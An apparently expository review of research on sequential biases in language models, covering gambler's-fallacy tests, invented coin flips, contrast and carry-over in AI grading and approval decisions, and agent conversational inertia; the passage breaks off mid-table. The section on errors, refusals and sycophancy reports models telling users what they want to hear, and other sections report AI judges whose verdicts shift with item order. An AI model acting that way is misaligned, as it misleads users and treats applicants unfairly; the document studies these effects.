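Several large models gave the correct probability every time when asked directly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put sixteen classic questions about human biases to twelve models. For the gambler's fallacy, they adapted an example from the economist Matthew Rabin, asking each model to imagine tossing an unbiased coin 150 times, with the last toss landing heads, and give the probability that the next would be tails. The model also had to rate its confidence and explain its answer in under fifty words. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each answered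 correctly in all 100 runs at a temperature of 0.5.

This test is easy because the prompt calls the coin unbiased and mentions only one head, whereas the fallacy usually concerns streaks. People who invent flips favor the opposite side only slightly after a single outcome, and more strongly as a streak grows. A hundred runs with the same wording show that an answer is stable, but not how the model would respond to a different question.

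The models may have answered the coin question correctly because it is a famous puzzle and they had learned the answer. Llama 3 70B got five of the ten questions about beliefs wrong in most runs, but it never missed the coin question. A less familiar question describes two urns with the same mix of red and green beads. It asks whether nine draws with replacement from the small urn or fifteen from the large one give a better chance of identifying the majority colour. Fifteen draws are better, but in all 100 runs GPT-4 gave the wrong answer that people commonly give. Since psychologists trace the gambler's fallacy to mistaken beliefs about small samples, a correct answer about one coin is weak evidence that a model understands sampling in general.

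Bini and colleagues also tested forecasts based on a series of past values, which is closer to predicting after a streak. They showed six models a chart of forty values, each equal to a constant plus ρ times the previous value plus random noise. Here ρ measures persistence, or how much of a high or low value carries over to the next. The models forecast later values over several rounds, and the researchers calculated the ρ implied by those forecasts.

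The smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash) forecast as if the series were more persistent than it was. After a high value, their next forecast was too high, which is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. Forecasts from the larger models in the same families implied a persistence close to the true value, ρ. Giving models more information about how the series worked increased the human-like tendency to overestimate persistence, so stating the rules in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model will apply them. Each round also included the model's earlier forecasts, and some of the excess persistence may come from staying close to those answers.

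A second benchmark, *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), lists the gambler's fallacy but does not measure it. It classifies the fallacy as "randomness misperception", within a larger family of biases in how models process information. It scores that family using a dataset that covers seven other biases, including a preference for whichever option comes first.

The appendix to *CogBias* says that a 2023 paper by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found the gambler's fallacy in GPT models, but it gives no figures. The 2023 paper's title describes reasoning biases that had "disappeared in ChatGPT". The citation is therefore not enough to show that GPT models commit the fallacy.

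### Writing flips with a stated probability

In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Eric Bigelow and four colleagues studied both the coin flips that models generate and how models respond to flips they are given. In the first set of experiments, they asked OpenAI models to generate 1,000 flips of a weighted coin and told them the chance of tails. They supplied "Heads" as the first flip to fix the format. For each model, they collected 200 sequences at temperature 1 for each of thirteen chances of tails, from 5% to 95%, and analysed the first fifty flips of each sequence.

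Text-davinci-003 produced tails at roughly the stated probability, with some bias towards one half. The share of tails varied less between its sequences than it would for a real coin, and the excess alternation described earlier appeared across the range of stated probabilities. GPT-4's share of tails matched the stated probability more closely and varied even less between sequences.

By contrast, ChatGPT, the version of GPT-3.5 that showed no clear tendency to alternate, eventually repeated "Tails" over and over in most sequences when the stated chance of tails was above one half. A model showing the gambler's fallacy would not get stuck like this, because a run of tails would make it more likely to predict heads.

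To describe the avoidance of runs, Bigelow and colleagues used a rule based on limited memory. If p is the stated chance of tails and m is the share of tails among the last five flips, then

P(next flip is tails) = 2p − m,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. For a fair coin, three tails in the last five flips give a 40% chance of tails, and five heads in a row make tails certain. Under this rule, a run of eight heads could never occur.

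The rule fitted text-davinci-003's flips better than an assumption of independence did, but the fit was only partial. The model reused some stretches of twenty flips more often than the rule predicts. It also produced thousands of different stretches, so it probably wasn't just copying sequences from its training text. Even a good fit would not show that the model has a belief about coins, since the rule only describes how a writer might keep recent flips balanced.

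When the prompt stated a probability of exactly 50%, or called the coin "fair" or "unweighted", the GPT models mostly produced strict alternation ("Heads, Tails, Heads, Tails"). This pattern didn't dominate at 49% or 51%. A general belief that tails is due after heads should apply almost as strongly to a 51% coin as to a 50% one, so the strict alternation looks more like a response to the prompt's wording than a consequence of such a belief.

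### From random-looking flips to exact repetition

In another set of experiments, the researchers supplied a repeating pattern, such as HTH or HTT, and varied how many times it appeared. They told the model that the flips might come from a fair coin or from "some non-random algorithm", then recorded the probability it gave to each of the 64 possible six-flip continuations. Only three of these repeat HTT exactly, one for each point in the pattern where the continuation could start.

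A model that gave heads and tails equal probability on every flip would give those three continuations a combined probability of 4.7%. If it instead matched the proportion of tails in the flips, two thirds, but still treated them as independent, it would give them 6.6%. The probability can approach 100% only if the model's predictions also depend on the order of the flips.

With a short context, the later model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct spread its probability over many continuations, as if the flips were random. As the pattern continued, the model shifted sharply to predicting repetition with near certainty. The diagrams for HTT show this shift between 6 and 18 flips. Text-davinci-003 changed more gradually and never gave repetition as high a probability.

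To repeat HTT, a model has to write two tails in a row, which the gambler's fallacy would make less likely. Bigelow and colleagues found similar results when the prompt described only a fair coin with a 50% chance of each side. A model shown eight heads might therefore continue the streak even if the prompt rules out any bias. This is only a prediction, however, because a repeating pattern such as HTT differs from an unbroken streak.

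To test whether the model had lost track of the task and was copying nearby text, the researchers added a long list of alternating flips after the word "Answer" in ten multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and psychology. For most questions, text-davinci-003 still gave a substantial probability to an answer letter after hundreds of tokens of flips.

This is evidence against complete forgetting, but the control used text-davinci-003, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct showed the sharpest change to repetition. In the same test, text-davinci-003 usually gave "Tails" a probability close to 1 after "Heads", although the question had nothing to do with coins. A model can evidently continue an alternating list without being prompted to think about chance.

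Bigelow and colleagues also asked models directly whether a sequence came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. They tested text-davinci-003 on nine repeating patterns. When the model was shown a short stretch of a pattern, it gave a high probability to "random". Past a certain length, which differed between patterns, it gave an equally high probability to "non-random". The average probability of "random" fell almost to zero as the patterns got longer, but stayed around 60% as twenty sequences of real random flips got longer. The model was therefore reacting to the pattern and not just to a longer prompt.

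Not all newer or larger models behaved this way. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct switched sharply when continuing flips, but its judgments changed sharply for only some patterns. Among the open-weight models, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2 trained further to favour higher-rated answers made the sharp change, while smaller models and large ones without that kind of training had fairly flat curves.

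### Whether models update like Bayesians

Bigelow and colleagues interpret these changes as a form of Bayesian reasoning. On this view, the context changes the probability of each hypothesis about where the flips come from. The model can then predict the next flip by averaging over the hypotheses, as Dorst's simulated observers do, or by selecting the most probable hypothesis and treating it as true. The researchers argue that the sharp changes suggest selection, because averaging would change the predictions gradually.

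The eight-heads case shows why this inference is weak. Suppose that a reasoner starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sequence is all heads by design, and otherwise assumes a fair coin. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the design. The two methods then give these chances of another head:

| Heads seen in a row | Averaging | Selecting the likelier hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 50% |
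| 8 | 60% | 50% |
| 12 | 90% | 100% |
| 16 | 99% | 100% |

Under selection, the prediction jumps from 50% to 100% at the tenth head. Under averaging, it also stays nearly flat, rises steeply and then levels off, so an S-shaped curve is compatible with both methods when the pattern starts out improbable. In this example, an averaging reasoner needs only six or seven flips to go from 10% to 90% confidence in the pattern, so a change would have to be faster than that to be evidence for selection. Averaging looks gradual in the paper's illustration because the two hypotheses there start at 25% and 75%, and the less probable one needs little evidence to catch up.

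Neither method produces the gambler's fallacy with these two hypotheses, because the chance of heads is 50% under a fair coin and 100% under the pattern. A Bayesian would give heads less than a 50% chance only if they also considered a process in which streaks tend to end, like the "Switchy" hypothesis in Dorst's simulations.

The repeating patterns also can't show whether models correctly infer a biased coin, because a model can predict the next flip from the order alone. A direct test would give the model flips in random order, with 80% heads for example, and compare its probability of heads on the next flip with what a Bayesian would expect from the count. If the model uses only the count, shuffling the flips should not change its probability.

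### From alternating flips to a belief that tails is due

It is tempting to conclude that a model which alternates too often must believe that tails is due after heads. The argument has three premises:

1. When it invents flips, the model switches sides more often than a fair coin would.
2. After heads, it therefore gives the token "tails" a probability above one half, on average.
3. That token probability is the model's estimate of how a real coin would land.

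If all three premises were true, the model would predict tails after heads. Researchers have measured the first premise in several models. The second follows when they sample at temperature 1, because the model's probabilities then determine how often it switches.

The third premise is the weak one, because a token probability reflects how the text is likely to continue, and the text here is an invented sequence. A model that predicted human-written coin flips perfectly would write tails after heads about 60% of the time, because people do. The same model could correctly answer 50% when asked about a real coin. Its 60% would be an accurate prediction of what people write and would involve no mistake about coins.

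GPT-4 answered one half every time Bini and colleagues asked their question. But when Van Koevering and Kleinberg asked it for a series of coin flips, it switched sides in about five of every seven pairs of neighbouring flips. The prompts differed, and the model versions may have too, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, it shows why switching too often doesn't by itself establish the gambler's fallacy.

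Writing habits that vary with the prompt fit the results better than an underlying belief that outcomes must even out. Such a belief doesn't explain why strict alternation dominated at a stated 50% but not at 49% or 51%, or why models repeat tails when a supplied pattern calls for it. It is still possible that the model has memorised "one half" and that its invented flips show what it expects, since a correct answer to a familiar question is weak evidence too.

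A better test would give the same model the eight heads in three ways. The first prompt would present them as recorded flips of a fair coin and ask for the probability of another head. The second would present the same record and ask for a one-word forecast, and the experimenter would read the probabilities the model assigns to "heads" and "tails". The third would ask the model to continue an invented sequence that begins with the eight heads. Repeating all three with eight tails would control for any preference for one word.

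If the model tends to switch after a streak only when it invents a sequence, it has a habit of writing alternating flips. If its one-word forecasts also tend towards a switch, its predictions show the gambler's fallacy, even when it states a probability of exactly one half.

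## When earlier items push later verdicts the other way

Essays and loan applications, unlike fair coin flips, can be good or bad. Suppose a language model marks thirty essays in one context and fails a borderline essay because it has just passed three others. The verdicts show negative recency, as invented coin flips do, and a student gets a worse mark because of the essay's position in the order. The cause is harder to identify than with coin flips, because the earlier essays differ in quality as well as in verdict.

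### Three possible causes

The model might treat a fail as due after three passes, which is the gambler's fallacy applied to real items. Contrast might also make an ordinary essay look weak after three excellent ones. Or the model might keep to a quota, such as passing about half of the essays, and become stricter once it has passed too many. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes a similar "generosity-erosion effect" in hiring, where interviewers grade a candidate more harshly to make up for earlier generosity.

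All of these causes make a pass less likely after a run of passes. An experimenter can tell them apart by writing the earlier essays and verdicts into the context and changing one thing at a time. The table shows what verdict to expect on the next essay under each cause.

| Change to the earlier essays | Expecting verdicts to even out | Contrast | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts change from fail to pass, texts stay the same | Fewer passes | No change | Fewer passes |
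| Texts improve from adequate to excellent, verdicts stay at "pass" | No change | Fewer passes | No change |
| "Pass" verdicts move nearer the end, their number and the texts stay the same | Fewer passes | No change | No change |

If an experiment changes only the verdicts on earlier essays, those essays should be borderline so that either verdict is believable. Researchers can also ask the model to predict the next verdict before showing it the next essay. After a run of passes, a model that expects verdicts to even out should already lean towards a fail. A contrast effect should not appear at this point, because the model has no new essay to compare with the earlier ones.

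### Judges, loan officers and umpires

Experienced professionals also tend to reverse their last decision. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) studied asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. All three groups were less likely to make a positive decision after a positive one than after a negative one.

The asylum data covered 150,357 decisions by 357 judges. Courts assign cases to judges at random and judges hear them in order of filing, so a strong case shouldn't make the next one weaker. Across all decisions, judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a refusal. The gap grew to 3.3 points once the researchers excluded judges who granted or refused almost every case of a given kind and kept only pairs of similar cases heard on the same day.

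In an experiment, the loan officers reviewed six old applications per session in random order. When they earned as much for approving a bad loan as a good one, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one than after rejecting it. Among officers with moderate approval rates, the gap was 23 points. The gap shrank when pay depended on accuracy.

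The bias reverses fewer decisions than these gaps suggest. If d is the gap and a is the share of positive decisions, the bias reverses a share of 2da(1 − a) of all decisions. This is about 9% for the moderate loan officers and 1.6% for the asylum judges with the 3.3-point gap.

Baseball umpires provide the best check on mistakes, because a tracking system records where each pitch crosses the plate. Over about 1.5 million pitches, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call was a strike, even for pitches in the same place. Earlier calls matter most when the current evidence is weak. The effect was ten to fifteen times larger for pitches near the edge of the strike zone than for obvious ones.

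The researchers then tried to separate the causes. Under a quota, only the number of recent positive decisions should matter, but the order mattered too. Judges who had refused one applicant and then granted asylum to another were 3.7 percentage points less likely to grant the next application than judges who had refused two in a row. Judges who had granted and then refused did not differ significantly from those who had refused twice, even though one of their last two decisions was also a grant. Umpires showed the same sensitivity to order. Loan officers did not, but their sample was much smaller.

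Contrast was harder to exclude. It predicts that an outstanding case should hurt the next applicant more than a case that barely succeeded. For judges and loan officers, the quality of the previous case made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the decision on it. This favours the gambler's fallacy, but their measures of quality were rough, and the decision may have reflected merits that those measures missed. Umpires were also slightly more likely to reverse themselves after an obvious strike, as contrast predicts. The researchers concluded that the gambler's fallacy fitted best but that they couldn't rule out contrast.

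The loan experiment also had a flaw that matters for tests of AI judges. Most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so the next loan was good 60% of the time after a good loan and 80% of the time after a bad one. An officer who knew this would have been right to expect a reversal. The officers didn't know, and they reversed themselves least when accuracy paid most, whereas officers exploiting the balance would have done so more as the pay for accuracy rose.

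### AI judges that accept and reject proposals

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found similar reversals in three language models. They gave the same 30 research proposals to Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 200 random orders. Each time, the model judged all 30 in one context, accepting or rejecting each proposal. Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance.

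Some of this 6.4-point gap could arise without any bias, because every batch contained the same 30 proposals. Suppose a model always accepts the same 20. After it accepts one, 19 of the other 29 are proposals it accepts, and after it rejects one, 20 of the other 29 are. This produces a gap of 1/29, or 3.4 points, which is the most that a fixed set of 30 can produce. The 95% interval for Gemini's gap runs from 3.9 to 8.9 points, so the repeated set doesn't explain all of it.

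Li and Ding also fitted a statistical model that controls for the quality of each proposal. In this model, accepting one proposal made all three judges less likely to accept the next. By their estimates, if a proposal has a 50% chance of acceptance after a run of rejections, a single acceptance just before it lowers that chance to about 37% for Gemini and 26% for Claude. Claude's verdicts also depended on the two verdicts before the previous one, and three acceptances in a row lower the chance to about 15%.

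These results show negative recency but not its cause. An accepted proposal is usually a good one, so the next proposal may be judged more harshly because it looks worse by comparison or because the previous verdict was an acceptance. A simple quota fits Claude's results less well, because the latest verdict had a much larger effect than the two before it.

The same data could test contrast better than the asylum records did. Each model judged each proposal 200 times, so a proposal's acceptance rate is a good measure of how that model rates it. The fitted statistical model includes the previous verdict but not the previous proposal's quality. Adding that quality would show whether an excellent proposal lowers the next one's chance of acceptance more than a barely accepted proposal does.

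AI judges don't always reverse themselves, however, and Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, reports shifts towards earlier verdicts in a test of twelve models.

### Relevance scores after good and bad passages

In an earlier experiment, Chen, Liu and colleagues (*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, 2024) directly varied the quality of the preceding items. They asked models to score how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a complete answer). The ten queries, including one about the life cycle of the flea, came from a standard collection for testing search engines, which includes human scores for each passage.

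Each trial used two batches that ended with the same four or eight passages, all with a human score of 2. One batch began with highly relevant passages (human score 3) and the other with irrelevant passages (human score 0). Each query had 20 trials, run at temperature 0. If the models judged each passage independently, the later passages would get the same scores in both batches.

Instead, the later passages usually scored lower after relevant ones, which researchers call threshold priming. The table shows the size of the drop, averaged over the ten queries. A negative number means the later passages scored higher.

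| Model | 4 earlier, 4 later passages | 4 earlier, 8 later | 8 earlier, 8 later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

These are large shifts on a four-point scale. For the flea query, GPT-3.5 gave the same passages an average score of 1.84 after eight irrelevant passages and 0.61 after eight relevant ones. The experiment didn't test the later passages on their own, so it's unclear whether the relevant passages lowered the later scores or the irrelevant ones raised them.

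Llama 2 70B slightly reversed direction in the longest batches. The overall difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and its direction varied by query. Scores were significantly higher after relevant passages for five queries and significantly lower for two. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may have stayed close to its earlier scores, which would be carry-over, but they didn't test this.

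In a follow-up, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) used more queries (the paper gives both 49 and 39) and added two Llama 3 models alongside GPT-3.5. They tried to reduce threshold priming by asking the models to adopt a personality, such as one high in openness. They report how often each of ten personalities produced a smaller gap than the default prompt across eight batch designs, but they don't report the size of the gaps.

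The personalities reduced the gap in 60 of 80 comparisons for the smaller Llama 3 model, but in only 27 of 80 for GPT-3.5. The researchers also ignored the direction of the gap, so a model that stayed close to its earlier scores would count the same as one that moved away from them. The follow-up therefore doesn't show how strong contrast is in newer models.

### Why this is not yet the gambler's fallacy

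Threshold priming fits the definition of contrast because later judgments move away from the level of the earlier items. Showing the gambler's fallacy would also require evidence that the model predicted a lower score because it had just given high ones. In this experiment, the relevant passages were better texts and presumably got higher scores too, so either the texts or the scores could have caused the shift.

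The format also made comparison easy, because the whole batch was in the prompt before the model wrote its first score. The model could judge later passages against the relevant ones. An asylum judge, by contrast, has to decide one case before hearing the next.

If a model only expected streaks to break, a single low score would end the streak, and the passages after it would no longer be affected. The effect should then be much weaker when averaged over eight later passages than over four. For GPT-4o, it fell only from 0.59 to 0.50. This looks more like a lasting change of standard, although a quota could also affect scores throughout the batch. Scores for each position would be better evidence than these averages.

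### Changing the facts and the verdicts separately

In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used much newer models and included the manipulation that the relevance experiment lacked. They wrote 65 borderline requests for refunds, warranty repairs and similar claims under nine paraphrased company and government policies. A model decided each request after seeing three past cases that were near-copies of it. The researchers could change the facts of those cases, or keep the facts and change the recorded decisions.

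In one refund request, an Airbnb guest complained that the hot water ran out after ten minutes. With no past cases shown, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved a refund in three of six attempts. After three stronger complaints with no decisions attached, including one about a stay with no running water, it approved none of six. After three weak complaints, such as one about a shower head that sprayed slightly to one side, it approved all six.

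Across all 65 requests, DeepSeek approved 51.5% when it saw no past cases. The table gives its approval rates with them.

| Decisions recorded for the past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 40.0% | 76.7% |
| None shown | 34.6% | 58.5% |
| All "deny" | 6.4% | 32.1% |

In every row, approval was 24 to 37 points lower after strong cases than after weak ones. Contrast therefore doesn't depend on the recorded decision. The middle row also has a baseline, which the relevance experiment lacked. Relative to that baseline, strong cases lowered approval by 17 points, while weak ones raised it by only 7.

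Changing "deny" to "approve" in the recorded decisions raised DeepSeek's approval by an average of 39.1 points, whereas the gambler's fallacy predicts a decrease.

Yao and colleagues repeated the test on three Claude and three GPT models, with two sets of past cases. With no decisions shown, all six models approved fewer requests after strong cases, by 13 to 41 points. Current models therefore show contrast, including the large models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

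The recorded decisions had less consistent effects. Three of the six models followed them, and two showed no clear effect on average. The sixth, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an approval rate 7.9 percentage points lower on one set of cases when the past decisions were approvals. On the other set, the difference was 3.1 points and not statistically significant. This is the only sign in the experiment of a model moving away from the earlier verdicts themselves, and it would also be expected if the model were keeping to a quota.

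The experiment is an imperfect test for the gambler's fallacy. The past decisions came from a company's records, so a model has some reason to treat them as a guide to how the company applies its policy. That could hide a weaker expectation that decisions should even out. The past cases were also near-copies of the request, which makes them easy to compare, so contrast between thirty unrelated essays might be smaller.

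Contrast may be partly sensible. The policy excludes "minor inconveniences" without defining them, and a stay with no water helps show what a major one looks like. Three human annotators found that the written policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests they examined. Even so, two guests with the same complaint can get different answers because of the cases that happen to appear beside theirs.

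### Answer keys and the third C in a row

Multiple-choice tests rule out contrast between items as an explanation, because a correct answer labelled C is no better than one labelled B. If a model avoids C after two Cs in a row, it must be reacting to the earlier letters. But this isn't necessarily a mistake, because people who write tests also avoid long runs of one letter.

In *Seek Whence*, Bar-Hillel and Attali (2002) examined the answer keys of ten real SATs. In the five-option sections, the correct letter matched the previous one 16% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. No letter was correct more than three times in a row, although random keys would have contained about seven longer runs. Israel's testing institute had a similar unwritten rule against runs longer than three, and stopped balancing its keys in 1999 because of this research.

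The SAT figures show how much a test taker can learn from the answer letters alone. The keys contained 172 runs of at least two identical answers, and only 20 reached three. After two identical answers, the same letter therefore came up again about 12% of the time, leaving an average of about 22% for each of the other four letters.

Suppose the last two correct answers were C, and a model is unsure of the next question, where the content alone makes C 60% likely and B 40%. Adjusting for the key changes the odds of C against B to 0.60 × 0.12 to 0.40 × 0.22, which makes C only 45% likely, so B is the better guess. If the content made C 90% likely, C would still be 83% likely after the adjustment, and the model should keep it.

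Guessing the least-used letter works even better than avoiding runs. Bar-Hillel and Attali simulated test takers who answered every question they knew and gave the least-used letter for the rest. Those who knew 60% of the answers guessed the others correctly 28% of the time, compared with about 21% by chance. The strategy added 10 to 16 points to the verbal score. It is therefore sound reasoning on a test with a balanced answer key, but it gains nothing if a computer has shuffled the options.

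Human test takers don't seem to use these clues much. Bar-Hillel and Attali report that people hardly ever abandon a correct answer because it continues a run, and that test takers' answers contain longer runs than any in the real keys. A model trained on human tests might have learned the pattern in the keys, the habits of test takers, or neither.

No published study appears to have measured whether language models avoid repeating an answer letter across questions in one prompt. To test this, an experimenter could first take four-option questions that are difficult for the model and record its probability for each answer in separate calls. Each difficult question, with its correct answer at C, would then follow six easy ones whose options are arranged so that the correct letters form a chosen sequence.

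A model that shows the gambler's fallacy should give C a lower probability after ABDCCC than after CCCABD. A model that only counts letters should give C the same probability after both, since each contains three Cs, and should favour C after ABDABD. Carry-over would raise the probability of C after ABDCCC, so finding no difference between ABDCCC and CCCABD could mean that carry-over and the gambler's fallacy cancel out.

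The experimenter should also repeat the test with each letter in the role of C, because a model might share people's preference for middle positions. In the study *Guess where*, both test writers placing the correct answer and test takers looking for it strongly preferred middle positions in isolated questions.

Finally, half of the prompts should state that a teacher wrote the test and half that a computer placed the correct answers at random. On the teacher's test, the model could have a sound reason to avoid a fourth C in a row, based on what it knows about teachers. It commits the gambler's fallacy if it avoids a fourth C just as much on the randomized test because it expects another letter.

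## When earlier answers are repeated in later ones

A model that has just passed three essays might instead become more likely to pass the fourth. This shift towards the model's earlier answers is called carry-over, and it produces positive recency. Carry-over and contrast can act in the same context, as they did in DeepSeek's refund decisions. If the two effects had been equally strong there, changing the facts and verdicts of the past cases together would have made no difference.

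### Why a model would copy its own answers

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt, a method called few-shot prompting. A prompt might contain four film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and a fifth for the model to label. The examples show which labels to use and roughly where the line between them falls.

In 2021, Tony Zhao and four colleagues reported two biases in this method. Majority-label bias is a tendency to predict the most common label among the examples. Recency bias is a tendency to predict the labels of the last few examples, which this report calls positive recency. If the labels run positive, positive, positive, negative, majority-label bias makes the model more likely to answer "positive" for the next review, while recency bias makes it more likely to answer "negative".

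When a model answers the last of thirty questions in one context, it can see the first 29 questions and its own answers to them. These look much like worked examples that a user might have supplied, and following them would be sensible if someone else had written the answers. Suppose, for example, that a human grader is equally likely to be lenient, passing 80% of borderline essays, or strict, passing 20%. The chance that a borderline essay passes is then 50% at the start, 68% after the grader has passed one such essay and 79% after three.

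This reasoning goes wrong when the model is the grader. Its verdict on the first borderline essay may depend on a random draw, and if the model treats that verdict as evidence of a standard, the draw affects the rest of the batch. The model can then grade the same essays leniently in one batch and strictly in another.

### Errors, refusals and sycophancy

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) tested whether hallucination, refusal and sycophancy recur within a conversation. They counted any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. They tested sycophancy, which is telling users what they seem to want to hear, with two sets of questions. In one, the user confidently stated a wrong answer. In the other, the user gave the right answer but expressed strong self-doubt, and the model counted as sycophantic if it failed to confirm the answer clearly.

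For each dataset, the researchers ran 100 conversations of twenty turns with each of three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They took the most probable token at every step and labeled each reply using key phrases or matching text. In a manual check of 900 replies, 6.5% of the labels were wrong.

The table compares how often a behaviour occurred when the previous reply had shown it with how often it occurred when the previous reply had not. The gap is the difference between these two rates, and it would be zero if the previous reply had no effect. The first three columns of figures are averages across the three models, with gaps calculated before rounding. The last two columns give the gaps from two further tests.

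| Behaviour and questions | Rate after it occurred | Rate after it did not | Gap in points | Gap with questions shuffled | Gap on the same questions, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 59 | 4 | 5 |
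| Sycophancy, self-doubting user | 55% | 23% | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user | 25% | 11% | 14 | 6 | 13 |

The gap in the main test averages 31 points. In a long series with two possible states, this gap equals the lag-1 autocorrelation, so the autocorrelation here is about 0.31. People's invented coin flips have an autocorrelation of about −0.2, which is weaker and in the opposite direction.

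However, much of the gap may come from the order of the questions rather than the model's earlier replies, because the researchers arranged the questions so that each resembled the one before. Suppose half of the requests concern weapons and half concern taxes, and a model refuses all the weapons requests and none of the tax requests. With the requests sorted by topic, nearly every reply would match the previous one, even if the model received each request in a separate call.

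When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions, the average gap fell to about 5 points. They conclude that carry-over depends on a coherent conversation. But shuffling also removes the resemblance between neighbouring questions, which would shrink the gap even if the model used its history in the same way.

The test in the last column addresses part of this problem. It used 200 questions per dataset, kept those that Llama 3.1 had answered both with and without the behaviour, and compared answers to the same question after different earlier replies. The gaps average about 10 points, which is better evidence of carry-over than the 31 points in the main test. But the previous question could differ as well as the previous reply, so an alarming question might have made the model more cautious on the next one. A stricter test would keep both questions fixed and insert either a refusal or a helpful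 reply between them.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave similar results on the four datasets that did not involve refusal, again with similar questions placed together. Their gaps were 2 to 14 points for hallucination. For sycophancy, the gaps were 23 points for GPT-5 and 40 for Claude when the user was self-doubting, and 5 and −1 when the user was confident. Claude therefore showed no sign of carry-over with the confident user.

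For the open-weight models, the researchers also averaged each model's internal activity at the start of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that did not, and measured the angle between the two averages. Behaviours with larger angles recurred more, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eighteen combinations of model and dataset. The angles were 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination. Simhi and colleagues call this separation a "geometric trap" that holds a model in its current behaviour. But shuffling the questions removed most of the recurrence and left the angles much the same, so a large angle is not enough to make a behaviour recur.

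### Agents that see all their earlier replies

An agent is a model that acts over many steps, reading the result of each action before choosing the next. If it copies its earlier replies, it may keep trying a move that has already failed. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose that agents copy their earlier replies because they treat them as few-shot examples.

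Their evidence comes partly from attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Attention was unusually high along a diagonal, meaning that a model writing the tenth token of a reply, for instance, gave extra weight to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on earlier replies rose steadily, while the share on the user's messages stayed roughly constant.

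The researchers then varied how much history the agents could see in eight environments, including mazes, web shopping and household tasks. A window limited an agent to the six most recent rounds, while clipping let its history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to one. The table gives average scores across the eight environments.

| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Clipped history |
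|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

In the maze, Qwen3 scored 39 with its full history and 83 with a clipped history. But GPT-4o mini did better with its full history on the household tasks, scoring 62, against 52.5 with only the last six rounds.

These scores are consistent with agents copying themselves, but they could have other explanations. Cutting the history removes the results of earlier actions as well as the agent's replies, and it shortens the prompt. The scores also don't measure how often an agent repeated a move. Hiding only the agent's own replies while keeping all the results would test the idea more directly.

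Wan and colleagues also trained two of the models to prefer the actions they chose with a short history over those they chose with a long one. In Qwen3, this cut diagonal attention by about 11% and raised the score with clipping from 68.9 to 72.5. Llama 3.1 gained only 0.6 points with clipping and lost 0.4 with its full history. Less diagonal attention is therefore associated with better performance, but only weakly in Llama.

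Models also hold on to earlier work when they revise a single answer. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a problem in pieces, or gave them wrong conditions that were corrected in later turns. They picked conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model could usually solve the problem when it got all the information at once. GPT-4o then classified the cause of each failure and attributed 70% to 90% of the failures to earlier replies.

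GPT-4o also rated most final answers as strongly similar to the previous reply, about equally often whether the final answer was right or wrong. The models apparently kept their earlier reasoning whether or not it was sound. Both results depend on another model's judgment and concern a single problem worked on over several turns. Most of the earlier work on such a problem is still relevant, whereas a verdict on one essay is no reason to give the same verdict on the next.

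### A test of twelve models with an uncertain direction

The largest experiment on repeated verdicts is Temkit's *AMEL*, which collected 84,088 replies from 12 models. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether a piece of code was ready for use, a forum comment was appropriate or a meal was healthy. In the full design, a model judged each item ten times with no history and ten times after each of twelve histories of earlier questions and answers. Each history had 5, 10, 20 or 50 questions, and its answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

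Temkit concludes that models follow their history, but the published formula gives a different result. It defines a bias score as

score = P(target answer after the history) − P(target answer when judged alone).

The target is "no" after mostly-no and balanced histories, and "yes" after mostly-yes histories. So for the lopsided histories, a positive score means a shift towards the earlier answers. The average score after mostly-no histories was negative, which by this formula means "no" became less common, but Temkit interprets it as a shift towards "no".

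| Earlier answers | Reported score | Change in "no" by the formula | Change in "no" as Temkit interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
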